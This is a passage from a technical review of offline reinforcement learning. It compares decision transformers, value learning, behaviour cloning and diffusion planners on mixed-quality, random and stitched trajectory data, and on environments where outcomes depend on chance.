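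"Never got worse" describes averages, and individual results vary a lot between studies. On Hopper medium-replay with delayed rewards, Bhargava and colleagues report a score of 82.2 for the decision transformer. Omori and colleagues got 71.6 with the same settings, and 82.7 after removing the poorer trajectories. Differences of that size could easily hide a modest loss from poor data.

Bhargava and colleagues also trained on the worst X per cent of trajectories, which removes the good ones instead of diluting them. On medium-replay, they found that the decision transformer's scores rose 33 per cent faster than CQL's on average as better trajectories were added. On medium-expert, the two methods' scores rose at similar rates. This doesn't mean that either method could learn good behaviour from bad data.

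When rewards were delayed, CQL learned more from the worst tenth of the medium-expert data than from the best tenth. Bhargava and colleagues noticed that returns vary much more in the worst tenth. If every trajectory ends with nearly the same reward, a value function has little basis for ranking one action above another. A decision transformer trained on the best tenth can still copy the actions in those trajectories.

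### Adding random behaviour

In another experiment, Bhargava and colleagues added as much random data as there was in the original log. They generated it in two ways. In the first, a policy started from the usual states and chose every action at random. In the second, a trained decision transformer acted for several steps, took one random action and then carried on, so most of the added steps were competent. The two methods gave similar results, and the published figures average over both.

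The decision transformer and CQL each lost less than 10 per cent of their scores on average, while cloning lost more and sometimes failed outright on HalfCheetah. CQL's results varied widely. It lost at least 80 per cent of its score on the human Lift data, but its score nearly doubled on the human Can data. Cloning's score barely fell on the machine-generated Robomimic data, probably because failures already made up most of that data.

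The theory predicts the decision transformer's resilience. Random behaviour almost never achieves a high return, so adding it halves the share of good trajectories without removing any, and the ideal return-conditioned policy stays the same. The experiment shows that the decision transformer can ignore bad data when half the log is good enough, but it did not test logs without a good half.

### Demonstrators of different skill

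With Robomimic's human data, researchers can vary the operator's skill. Bhargava and colleagues trained on each pair of operators from the multi-human sets and on every combination of pairs. The scores are success rates averaged over Lift, Can and Square (in which the arm fits a square nut onto a peg).

| Operators | Demonstrations per task | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
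| One proficient operator | 200 | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 80.2 |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 54.2 | 29.8 | 65.1 |
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |
| Experienced and adequate | 200 | 65.3 | 39.3 | 82.2 |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 60.0 | 32.4 | 74.2 |
| Adequate and inexperienced | 200 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 67.4 |
| All six | 300 | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |

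Cloning performed best in every row. In these data, less skilled operators produce longer demonstrations, and Bhargava and colleagues conclude that all three methods deteriorate similarly when demonstrations are longer. That describes cloning fairly well. Its success rate fell from 80.2 per cent with the best pair of operators to 59.5 per cent with the worst, and adding the other four operators' demonstrations to the best pair's made almost no difference.

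The decision transformer, by contrast, succeeded about 53 per cent of the time with demonstrations from any single pair of operators, whatever their skill, and 72 per cent with demonstrations from all six. The number of demonstrations seems to have mattered more than who gave them. Most of the gain came from one task, Can, where success rose from 52.7 per cent with the experienced pair to 95.3 per cent with all six operators. The pattern needs confirmation, because several of the decision transformer's results have a reported spread of exactly zero, which is implausible for five separate training runs.

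Return conditioning cannot help much with these data, because every demonstration succeeds and earns the same return. Bhargava and colleagues confirmed this by training the same transformer without return tokens. On all eight human datasets they tried, this version's success rate was within three percentage points of the decision transformer's.

With demonstrations from the proficient operator, the decision transformer fell behind cloning on the longer tasks. It succeeded in 100 per cent of trials on Lift, 96 per cent on Can, 53 per cent on Square and 1 per cent on Transport, the longest task, while cloning scored 100, 95, 79 and 29 per cent. CQL fell from 93 per cent on Lift to zero on Transport. The transformer without return tokens did just as badly as the decision transformer on Square and Transport, so the weakness came from the network, or from having too few demonstrations to train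 it, and not from conditioning on returns. When Bhargava and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of random data, the decision transformer did best across the four tasks and cloning did poorly.

### Why "low-quality" data can be good enough

Bhargava and colleagues' case for the decision transformer on low-quality data rests largely on Robomimic's machine-generated sets, which are low in quality only on average. The Lift set contains 244 successful trajectories, and Omori and colleagues count 716 among the 3,900 in the Can set. Both counts exceed the 200 successful demonstrations in each of the "high-quality" sets, which come from a proficient operator.

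The way the data were made explains this. A controller that succeeded in 75 per cent of its 300 Lift attempts would produce 225 successes, so nearly all of the 244 could have come from the last of the five controllers. The log would then consist of one fairly good policy's attempts and about 1,200 failures from the other four.

This resolves the apparent conflict with Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose theory depends on return coverage rather than average quality. Here, about one attempt in six reaches the target. However, the theory needs good coverage from every starting state, and the counts are totals across all starting states. The cube starts in a different place each time, so some positions may have few successes.

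Removing the return tokens gives the clearest evidence that conditioning accounts for the transformer's success on these data. Without them, the transformer succeeded 60 per cent of the time on average across the four machine-generated datasets (Lift and Can, with dense and sparse rewards), about the same as the cloning network's 64 per cent. With them, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time. The network and the trajectories were the same, so the extra 31 points came from information about which attempts had gone well. Deleting the failures before cloning uses that information about equally well, as the earlier comparison with filtered cloning showed.

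### Removing the expert trajectories

In the appendix to the same paper, Bhargava and colleagues test the effect of diluting the expert data separately from the effect of removing it. They made their own data for Humanoid, a simulated body whose state has 376 dimensions. They generated 4,000 trajectories with an expert policy and another 4,000 with a policy about a third as good.

| Humanoid data | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning |
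|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 53.4 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Expert and mediocre | 52.6 | 54.1 | 13.7 |
| Mediocre only | 23.7 | 49.5 | 13.2 |

The decision transformer's score barely fell when mediocre trajectories made up half the data, but it fell by more than half when the expert trajectories were removed. CQL lost more than the decision transformer when the data were mixed but much less when the expert trajectories were removed, and it scored twice as high on the mediocre data alone. These results come from one difficult task, on which no method came close to the expert even with expert data. Still, they are what we would expect if return conditioning needs some expert trajectories and value learning depends on them less.

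Gajewski and colleagues' mixtures of expert and random robot-arm data point the same way.

Purely random data are the extreme case. Luo and Zhu report the scores of decision transformers before any online practice:

| Task | Random data | Medium-replay | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.1 | 38.1 | 46.5 |
| Walker2d | 4.5 | 56.2 | 48.0 |
| Ant | 31.4 | 84.3 | 86.2 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the policy trained on random data was barely better than acting at random. It scored higher on Ant, but Ant's reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so the score may reflect standing still more than walking. Value learning doesn't produce good policies from these datasets either, as CQL scored low on them in tests by Emmons and colleagues.

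Random data can be useful to a decision transformer. Random moves sometimes complete Key-to-Door, but random joint movements essentially never produce a running gait. The log's contents therefore depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on the policy that recorded it.

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison to multi-task models. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several methods on near-optimal and sub-optimal datasets of equal size, and every method did worse on the sub-optimal data. The paper's method beat its closest rival by 5.9 percentage points with near-optimal data and 6.4 with sub-optimal data, so a better design raised scores but hardly changed how much poor data lowered them.

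*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) split a log of agents learning to work together in a simulated warehouse into the first two-thirds of their training and the final third. Three methods, including versions of CQL and cloning, did worst when trained on the early data. The later data improved performance on the training tasks but helped little on new ones. The paper recommends using mostly good trajectories and keeping a few poor ones as negative examples.

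### Diffusion planners on mixed data

Nobody appears to have run equivalent experiments on Diffuser or Decision Diffuser, either by training them on the best and worst fractions of one log or by adding random data in measured amounts. The main evidence for how they handle mixed data is their scores on the standard D4RL datasets.

In the most widely quoted results, average scores are lower on medium-replay data than on medium-expert data by 32 points for both planners, 39 for the decision transformer and 29 for CQL. The planners therefore seem to depend on expert data about as much as CQL does. However, the drop varies more between tasks than between methods. In Ajay and colleagues' results, Decision Diffuser lost 51 points on HalfCheetah and only 12 on Hopper. The medium-replay datasets are also at most a tenth the size of the medium-expert ones, so the lower scores could be due to less data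 rather than worse data.

In a table by Lu and colleagues, a version of Diffusion-QL, the diffusion policy trained partly by Q-learning, beat Decision Diffuser by 2 points on medium-expert data, 8 on medium and 11 on medium-replay. This fits the idea that value estimates help most when expert trajectories are missing, though the methods also differ in whether they plan ahead. The same table uses the outdated CQL scores, so it does not reliably show how planners compare with CQL.

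*Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* shows more clearly what guidance contributes. The slow model that it distils does not use rewards, but an extra term in the fast model's loss favours actions with a high predicted return. On Hopper medium-replay, the score was 50.8 with no weight on the reward term and 108.3 with a weight of 0.8. Larger weights removed the gain, with scores of 50.5 at 1.5 and 17.0 at 2.0. The chosen weights ranged from 0 on two of the medium-expert datasets to 3.0 on Hopper medium. Imitation is nearly enough when expert trajectories are plentiful, but without them the model relies more on its return estimates.

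In the same paper, Diffuser scored 6.7 on random data, 70.6 on medium-replay, 79.6 on medium, 106.9 on medium-expert and 110.3 on expert data. The paper labels these scores Hopper, but the middle three match the Walker2d scores it reports elsewhere, so the task is uncertain. Whichever task it was, Diffuser failed with random data and did only slightly better with expert data than with medium-expert data, which is half expert. The paper's own method scored 31.8 on random data, better than Diffuser but still far from competent.

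*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test. Its planner uses diffusion to generate a subgoal, a nearby state to aim for (25 steps ahead in AntMaze), and guidance steers that choice towards the final goal. A second network, trained with a learned value function, moves the robot to the subgoal. The design is therefore a hybrid, but the planner learns only from recorded futures. The paper compares it with hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), which uses a learned value function to choose subgoals as well as to reach them.

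| AntMaze data | Diffusion subgoals | HIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Large maze, purposeful trajectories | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Large maze, 25% of those trajectories | 83.0 | 79.8 |
| Large maze, 10% of those trajectories | 52.8 | 19.4 |
| Large maze, aimless trajectories | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| Medium maze, aimless trajectories | 60.4 | 32.4 |

A noisy expert heading for random goals produced the purposeful trajectories. The aimless ones came from a trained walking controller that changed direction at random every 10 steps, with heavy noise added to its actions. In the large maze, discarding 90 per cent of the purposeful data did less harm than replacing it with aimless data, so quality mattered more than quantity over this range. In the medium maze, the planner still succeeded 60 per cent of the time when trained only on aimless data, compared with 98 per cent on purposeful data.

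This result is the best support for the view that a diffusion planner can work without expert trajectories. But the controller that produced the aimless data could already walk, so the data still contained skilled movement. HIQL also did better than the planner in a third maze, where random teleporters make the outcome depend on chance.

**Using random data to learn what actions do.** A model can learn the effects of actions from random behaviour, because the physics does not depend on why an action was chosen. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* trains two diffusion models, a planner and a dynamics model. At each denoising step, the planner proposes states and actions, then the dynamics model corrects the states to fit the actions. The dynamics model can learn from low-quality data that would teach the planner to propose poor actions.

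*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) tested a related idea without diffusion. An agent had to navigate between two rooms after learning from trajectories in which it moved at random and mostly stayed near its starting point. Methods that learned a goal-reaching policy directly from these data struggled. A method that used them only to learn the dynamics, and then searched for a plan, did better. Diffuser learns the dynamics and the behaviour together, so when it learns from random data how the world responds, it also learns to act at random.

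### Results by type of mixture

The table gives normalised scores for locomotion, and success rates for Robomimic and AntMaze. A dash marks a combination that the listed studies did not test.

| Data | Decision transformer | Value learning | Cloning | Diffusion planner | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half expert, half mediocre (medium-expert) | 103.6 | CQL 105.4 | 47.7 | Decision Diffuser 103.7 | Bhargava and colleagues; Ajay and colleagues |
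| Many levels of skill, few or no experts (medium-replay) | 65.2 | CQL 78.4 | 14.6 | Decision Diffuser 71.4 | Bhargava and colleagues; Ajay and colleagues |
| One success in six attempts (Robomimic machine-generated, sparse reward) | 88 | CQL 30 | 57; 89 if filtered | – | Bhargava and colleagues; Omori and colleagues |
| Equal amount of random data added | Loses under 10% | CQL loses under 10% on average, with large swings | Loses more | – | Bhargava and colleagues |
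| Human demonstrators of varying skill, all successful | 52 to 72 | CQL 6 to 39 | 60 to 82 | – | Bhargava and colleagues |
| Skilled but aimless movement (medium AntMaze) | – | HIQL 32 | – | Diffusion subgoals 60 | *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* |
| Random movement only (locomotion) | 3.9 | CQL 10.1 | 2.6 if filtered | Diffuser 6.7, on one task | Emmons and colleagues; *Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* |

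## Whether parts of mediocre trajectories can be joined into a good one

A dataset can contain skilled behaviour even if none of its trajectories is worth copying from start to finish, as with the aimless AntMaze data. A method that learns from such data has to stitch. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines stitching as combining segments of different trajectories into trajectories that the dataset does not contain. A high score is therefore evidence of stitching only when no recorded trajectory already solves the task.

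### A path that no trajectory follows

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a minimal example with three states and two steps per episode. In state s₂, a good action earns 1 and a bad action earns 0. Nothing else earns a reward. The log contains two kinds of trajectory:

- Some start in s₀. Half of these move to s₂, where they always take the bad action. The other half take a different first action. All of them earn 0.
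- The others start in s₁, move to s₂ and take the good action. All of them earn 1.

The best path from s₀ is to move to s₂ and take the good action there. The log contains both steps, but never one after the other in the same trajectory.

Q-learning finds this path by working backwards:

Q(s₂, good) = 1 and Q(s₂, bad) = 0

Q(s₀, move to s₂) = 0 + max(1, 0) = 1

The other first action has a value of 0, so Q-learning moves to s₂ and takes the good action. The backup uses the value of s₂ regardless of where the agent came from.

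Return conditioning fails even with unlimited data. Every trajectory from s₀ earned 0, so the log has no example of how to earn 1 from there. With a target of 0, the ideal policy takes each of the two first actions half the time. If it reaches s₂, the target is still 0, because the agent has received no reward, and the policy takes the bad action. Raising the target to 1 on arrival at s₂ would give a policy without memory a 50 per cent success rate, but the usual rule only subtracts rewards from the target. Raising it would not help a decision transformer, because its input includes the history and no trajectory from s₀ took the good action in s₂.

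Zhou and colleagues prove two more general results, which hold even if the environment is deterministic and the log contains every action in every state. The first applies to return-conditioned policies without memory, which learn from separate examples of a state, a return-to-go and an action. Two tasks with different rewards can produce identical sets of examples, so a method that learns only from these examples must fail on at least one task.

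The second result applies to decision transformers with any length of history. Suppose two mediocre trajectories begin in the same state with different actions and earn the same return. The state and return don't identify which first action belongs to the best path, so the model sometimes takes the wrong one. The proof assumes that a decision transformer in an unfamiliar situation imitates a mixture of the recorded trajectories, which a real network may not do.

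### What trained networks do

A trained network outputs an action even for a target it has no example of, and it might extrapolate correctly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on their point-mass task, with a wall added to limit the routes to the goal. In the easier of two datasets, some trajectories start at the test position and move upwards, and others start on the left and move to the goal. An agent can reach the goal by following the first kind halfway and then switching to the second.

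RvS, which has no memory, did almost as well as the value-based methods and better than filtered cloning. The decision transformer failed completely. Every recorded trajectory that began at the test position went to the top, and the model went there too.

The harder dataset adds trajectories that go right from the test position, so the most common action there leads away from the useful path. On this dataset, RvS did no better than filtered cloning. It had therefore succeeded on the easier dataset by following the most common actions until it reached states from which logged trajectories led to the goal, not because of the high target return. TD3+BC, one of the two value-based methods, also struggled on the harder dataset, possibly because its cloning term favours common actions.

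### Why a diffusion planner might do better

Each denoising step in Diffuser adjusts each part of a plan using only nearby time steps, so the whole plan need not match any recorded trajectory. Suppose one recorded route runs from A to C and another from D to E, and the two share a corridor in the middle. If the corridor is longer than the stretch of plan that the network processes at once, every such stretch of a route from A to E also occurs in the data. Denoising therefore does not push the plan away from the new route.

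The V-shaped paths that Diffuser generated from straight recorded lines are the simplest demonstration. Each path has a single join, in a plane where only position matters. If the state also included velocity, two crossing lines would not share a state where they meet, because the agent would be moving in a different direction on each. For a walking robot, the joint positions would also have to match. The demonstration therefore shows that the planner can propose a new combination, but not that a robot could carry it out.

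Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion*, found that local filters are not enough. They tested several planners on starts and goals that never occurred together in training, so a solution had to combine recorded segments. Four versions of Diffuser, with filters spanning 5 to 25 time steps, all had a success rate of zero.

Their own planner, Hierarchical Diffuser, succeeded every time. It uses two diffusion models. The first generates only every K-th state of a plan, as subgoals. The second fills in the states between each pair of neighboring subgoals, which stay fixed. Because the gaps are independent, the second model can fill them all at once, and planning in the large maze took 3.3 seconds, compared with 9.9 for Diffuser.

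Chen, Deng and colleagues conclude that large filters harm generalisation to new combinations. Their results support this only weakly, because the smallest filters also failed and larger filters produced plans closer to the optimal ones.

### The AntMaze comparison

Lu and colleagues compare methods on the medium and large AntMaze datasets. They take all scores except Diffusion Veteran's from earlier publications. The Diffusion-QL score here is the better of its two published results.

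| Method | Medium, play | Medium, diverse | Large, play | Large, diverse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Decision Diffuser | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Diffuser | 6.7 | 2.0 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| CQL | 14.9 | 15.8 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 36.4 |
| IQL | 71.2 | 70.0 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 57.1 |
| Diffusion-QL | 87.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| Hierarchical Diffuser | – | 88.7 | – | 83.6 | – |
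| Diffusion Veteran | 89.0 | 87.4 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

In the table by Lu and colleagues, Diffuser and CQL appear to do better in the large maze than in the medium one, which is implausible. Chen, Deng and colleagues list Diffuser at 31.9 in the medium maze and 0.0 in the large one. The table by Lu and colleagues may have the medium and large scores swapped for these two methods, but that would not change the averages.

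The original planners did far worse than IQL, and the newer ones did far better. Several differences between the old and new planners could explain this. An inverse dynamics model is not enough by itself, since Decision Diffuser has one and scored 3.0. Diffusion Veteran uses a transformer and ranks candidate plans, but neither is essential, since Hierarchical Diffuser does well without them. It is built from two Diffusers and steers its plans with gradients.

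Unlike the two planners that failed, the two that succeeded plan in strides of several time steps, so the model does not have to generate every leg movement between distant points. On Maze2D, planning in strides alone raised Diffuser's average from 119.5 to 133.4, and adding the second model raised it to 139.9. Chen, Deng and colleagues do not report this ablation for AntMaze, so strides are the most likely explanation there, but this is unproven.

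None of these scores proves that a planner stitched trajectories together. Lu and colleagues report a substantial amount of optimal and near-optimal experience in the AntMaze data. Their count leaves out failed trajectories, so it doesn't show how common good ones are, only that some exist. The newer planners scored about twice as high as filtered cloning in these mazes, which could come from stitching or from making better use of complete routes.

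### Data that contain only short segments

A newer benchmark, OGBench, includes datasets that rule out complete routes. In its *Stitch* datasets, each trajectory crosses at most four cells of the maze, so a route through the largest maze has to combine up to eight of them. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, list these success rates, where PointMaze is the version with a simple moving point:

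| Method | PointMaze medium | PointMaze large | PointMaze giant | AntMaze medium | AntMaze large | AntMaze giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned IQL | 21 | 31 | 0 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| HIQL | 74 | 13 | 0 | 94 | 67 | 2 |
| Quasimetric RL | 80 | 84 | 50 | 59 | 18 | 0 |
| Hierarchical Diffuser | 24 | 17 | 0 | 71 | 36 | 0 |

Hierarchical Diffuser scored above 80 on D4RL's large AntMaze, but here it succeeded in only 36 per cent of attempts on the large maze and in none on either giant maze. So much of its earlier success probably depended on long recorded routes. Lee and Choi explain that a diffusion planner has difficulty generating coherent plans much longer than the trajectories it learned from.

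Value learning also failed in the giant AntMaze, although Bellman backups should be able to join the segments. Baek and colleagues attribute such failures to the weak learning signal when the only reward is hundreds of steps away. Quasimetric RL did best on PointMaze, probably because its distance estimates satisfy the triangle inequality, which builds stitching into the value function. If it estimates that B is 10 steps from A and C is 10 steps from B, its estimate of the distance from A to C can be at most 20 steps.

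Baek and colleagues replaced long chains of backups with an explicit search in a method called Graph-Assisted Stitching. It learns to map states into a space where distance approximates the number of steps between them. It then groups nearby states from all trajectories into nodes, links neighbouring nodes and finds the shortest path to the goal. A separate policy moves the agent from node to node. The method discards states where the recorded agent was moving inefficiently, because these would produce poor nodes. On the task that most required stitching, it scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method. It still needs value learning to estimate the distances.

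### Simulating the missing trajectories

The methods in the rest of this section keep sequence models and supply the trajectories that the log lacks. Zhou and colleagues do this for return conditioning with a learned simulator:

1. Train a dynamics model to predict the next state and reward from a state and action, and clone the behaviour policy with a diffusion model that can represent several different actions for one state.
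2. Begin in a recorded starting state. Sample an action from the cloned policy, predict the result with the dynamics model, and repeat to the end of the episode.
3. Keep the simulated trajectory if its predicted return is higher than any return in the log.
4. When enough trajectories have passed this test, train a return-conditioned policy on them.

If the three-state log contains equal numbers of trajectories from s₀ and s₁, two-thirds of all visits to s₂ end with the good action. The cloned policy moves from s₀ to s₂ half the time and, because it has no memory, then takes the good action two-thirds of the time. A third of simulated episodes from s₀ therefore earn 1, although no recorded trajectory from s₀ did. But the filter would have to compare each episode with recorded ones from the same start, because the trajectories from s₁ already earn 1.

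Zhou and colleagues designed a maze to test stitching. Half the trajectories in the data reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half took the first part of the short route and stopped. The best recorded return was 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for the decision transformer, 54.0 for behavior cloning on the best tenth of the trajectories, and 34.8 for CQL. The new method's average is so far above the best recorded return that it cannot come from copying a trajectory, which is clear evidence of stitching.

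The method was also the best of those tested on three simulated robot tasks. Some recorded trajectories cover only the first half of a task, such as opening a drawer. Others start with that half done and cover the second, such as taking out an object. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | First half, recorded | Second half, recorded | Cloning | Decision transformer | CQL | Simulated trajectories |
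|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 40 | 90 | 7 | 0 | 22 | 48 |
| Closed drawer | 70 | 60 | 38 | 0 | 11 | 51 |
| Blocked drawer | 90 | 60 | 61 | 0 | 34 | 68 |

The decision transformer never completed a task, but cloning did surprisingly well on the two drawer tasks. Its success rates were close to the 42 and 54 per cent obtained by multiplying the recorded success rates of each task's two halves. As with RvS on the easier dataset, following the usual behaviour led to the point where the halves join. Most of the stitching on these two tasks therefore needed no simulation. Simulation added 13 and 7 points on them, compared with 41 on pick and place.

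Simulation would not help in the earlier branching example, where a single policy without memory produced the whole log. A clone of that policy would take each branch with the same probability, so good long trajectories would be as rare in simulation as in the log. The method works best when the log mixes several kinds of behaviour that pass through the same states.

### Joining recorded segments before training

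Goal relabelling can add combinations with less computation. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from near B to C, the actions from A to B can also serve as examples of how to reach C. Ghugare and colleagues (2024) augment goals in this way for supervised methods. Baek and colleagues, who cite that work, caution that such approaches usually suit single tasks or simple goals and are harder to extend to images.

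DiffStitch, also from 2024, generates new transitions that connect one recorded trajectory to a more rewarding one. A diffusion model generates the states in between, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. In tests reported in *ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), DiffStitch raised IQL's average score on six D4RL AntMaze datasets from 57.3 to 65.3.

Lee and Choi's State-Covering Trajectory Stitching needs no rewards. It first learns a space in which distance represents the number of steps between states, as Graph-Assisted Stitching does. It then takes a random segment from the log, chooses a random direction in that space and looks for segments that begin near the end of the first. Each candidate's score is its progress in the chosen direction plus twice its novelty, where novelty is the average distance from the candidate's end to the nearest places already visited. A candidate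 with progress 1 and novelty 5 scores 11, so it is selected over one with progress 4 and novelty 2, which scores 8. A diffusion model then generates a smooth connection to the end of the selected segment, and the process repeats.

Training Hierarchical Diffuser on these longer trajectories raised its success rate from 0 to 87 per cent in the giant AntMaze and from 0 to 100 per cent in the giant PointMaze. On aimless data like that described earlier, its success rate in the large AntMaze rose from 13 to 98 per cent. These results show stitching, because the original data contained only short segments or undirected wandering.

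However, the method still depends on value learning. It learns its distance measure with a form of IQL and uses a value-based controller to carry out its plans. The new trajectories also helped methods that already use Bellman backups. HIQL's score in the giant AntMaze rose from 2 to 55 per cent, which suggests that backups join segments more easily when the data already contains some joined segments. Adding isolated synthetic transitions instead of whole trajectories did not help HIQL there.

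### Joins that are physically impossible

A generated segment that joins two trajectories can violate the environment's dynamics. Yu and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The method may choose a target that is close in a straight line but lies behind a wall. It may choose a reachable target but generate impossible states on the way. Or it may generate possible states but infer actions that do not lead from one to the next. A policy trained on such data learns to rely on moves that will fail.

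Researchers check generated transitions by running them in the real simulator. Lee and Choi put the simulator in the generated state s, carry out the generated action a, and measure the squared distance between the outcome and the generated next state s′:

error = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

where f is the simulator. If an action really moves a point from 2.0 to 2.3 but the generated trajectory has it arrive at 2.9, the error is 0.6² = 0.36. Lee and Choi found that their diffusion-generated connections had much smaller errors than segments simply placed end to end. For plans that consist only of positions, it is enough to count how many pass through a wall.

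A learner that has only the log cannot run either check, so ASTRO uses a learned dynamics model instead. It selects targets by the estimated number of steps to reach them rather than by straight-line distance. Its planner proposes actions to bridge the gap, and the dynamics model predicts where they lead. At the next denoising step, the planner uses the difference between the predicted and desired states to correct its actions.

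In OGBench's large AntMaze, 17.4 per cent of the transitions produced by a planner that generates states and infers actions were impossible, compared with 5.3 per cent of ASTRO's. Training on ASTRO's trajectories raised IQL's score in that maze from 26.2 to 51.7, while training on DiffStitch's raised it to 35.0. In the giant maze, IQL stayed at zero with either method. Yu and colleagues tested only value-based policies, so these results show that better joins help value learning, but not whether they would help a decision transformer.

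### Joining segments while planning

Compositional diffusion joins segments at planning time, without changing the training data. A model trained only on short segments generates several at once. Where neighbouring segments overlap, the sampler averages their noise estimates so that the segments agree.

Averaging can produce a bad plan when there are two good ways to continue. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a path that can pass through +1 or −1. If one segment heads for +1 and its neighbour for −1, the average is near 0, where no recorded path goes. In a maze, that point may be inside a wall. If eight segments each chose a side at random, they would all agree only once in 128 attempts on average. Real segments influence each other during denoising, so they agree more often than this, but agreement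 still becomes rarer as plans get longer. In the giant AntMaze, only 15 to 60 per cent of plans from CompDiffuser, an earlier method, avoided the walls, depending on the task.

Lee, Luo and colleagues detect bad averages by adding noise to a plan and denoising it again. A plan that resembles the data barely changes, but a point at 0 moves towards +1 or −1. The size of the change, together with any disagreement between overlapping segments, gives an error that the sampler reduces at each denoising step. The method requires no further training.

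| Method | Success in the giant AntMaze | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiffuser | 67% | 8.9 seconds |
| CDGS, which generates and discards many candidates | 83% | 56.7 seconds |
| Refined compositional diffusion | 89% | 4.6 seconds |

All three methods replan during the episode, which greatly affects success rates. Without replanning, CompDiffuser succeeded 29 per cent of the time and the refined version 69 per cent.

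This is the strongest evidence that prediction alone can join parts of different trajectories. No recorded segment leads from start to goal, the planner has no value function, and an inverse dynamics model turns the plan into actions. But the planner's problem is easier than the full task because it plans only the robot's position on the floor, so segments can join wherever they cross, regardless of how its legs are positioned. The user also supplies the goal and must set the number of segments in advance.

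The planner succeeded less often when it had to handle more than position. With camera images instead of coordinates, it succeeded 63 per cent of the time in the medium AntMaze and 18 per cent in the large one. Its success rate was 55 per cent when a robot arm had to rearrange four cubes, but a policy trained with Q-learning chose the actions in that task.

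## What goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance

Return conditioning copies the actions that preceded a high return, whether the agent acted well or was lucky. This does little harm on most of the benchmarks so far, because the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result. In traffic, or in a game against an unpredictable opponent, the policy can repeat an action that succeeded by luck and get a lower return.

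### Two gambles

Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolate the error in two examples with a single decision and a small probability ε, set here to 0.1.

In one example, a safe action always earns 0.9, while a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time and earns 0.5 on average. A return-conditioned policy conditioned on a return of 1, the highest in the log, always gambles because the safe action never earns 1. It earns only 0.1 on average. The loss is larger when the environment is more predictable. If the safe action earns 0.99 and the gamble pays off with probability 0.01, the policy still always gambles and earns 0.01 on average.

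Asking for 0.9 would solve that problem. No such target exists in the other example, where every attempt earns either 1 or 0. A good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the behaviour policy rarely tries it. A poor action succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A log of 1,000 attempts would typically contain:

| | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 100 | 90 | 10 |
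| Poor action | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Half the successes came from each action, so a policy conditioned on success takes each action half the time. It earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.9. With a target of 0, it would take the good action about 1 per cent of the time, and the log contains no other returns to use as targets. More data would not change these proportions. Q-learning averages the rewards for each action, gets 0.9 and 0.1, and always takes the good one.

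Conditioning improved on the behaviour policy in this second case, from 0.18 to 0.5, but made things worse in the first. Russo explains that copying successes never lowers the success rate, but earning exactly 1 is a different goal from earning a lot on average. To make the two goals agree, Russo's analysis scales returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success at random, with a probability equal to its return. Safe attempts then count as successes 90 per cent of the time and gambles 10 per cent. A policy that copies these successes plays safe 90 per cent of the time and earns 0.82 on average.

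Luck also distorts the training data. Suppose a random event puts a robot in an easy position 10 per cent of the time and in a hard position otherwise. If the robot always succeeds from the easy position and succeeds 10 per cent of the time from the hard one, the easy position accounts for 53 per cent of successes, 5.3 times its share of all attempts. Russo's bound on the performance loss from imperfect imitation grows with the square root of that ratio, so here it is 2.3 times as large as in a deterministic environment. This applies to both filtered cloning and return conditioning.

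### Why expert data soften the problem

Luck misleads the learner only if the log contains poor actions that sometimes succeed. The more often the behaviour policy already chooses well, the fewer such cases there are. In the success-or-failure example, the effect is large:

| Good action's share of the log | Its share after conditioning on success | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.17 |
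| 10% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.89 |

In a deterministic environment with unlimited data, return conditioning would need only a tiny share of good trajectories. When outcomes depend on chance, that share matters however large the dataset is, which strengthens the case that return conditioning needs mostly good data.

A badly chosen target can still produce a bad policy from good data. If 99 per cent of the attempts in the log took the safe action, which earns 0.9, and 1 per cent gambled, a target of 1 would produce a policy that always gambles. Cloning the top tenth of the trajectories would be much safer. Winning gambles would make up only 0.1 per cent of the log, so safe attempts would fill the rest of the top tenth and the cloned policy would gamble 1 per cent of the time.

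### Conditioning on what the agent controls

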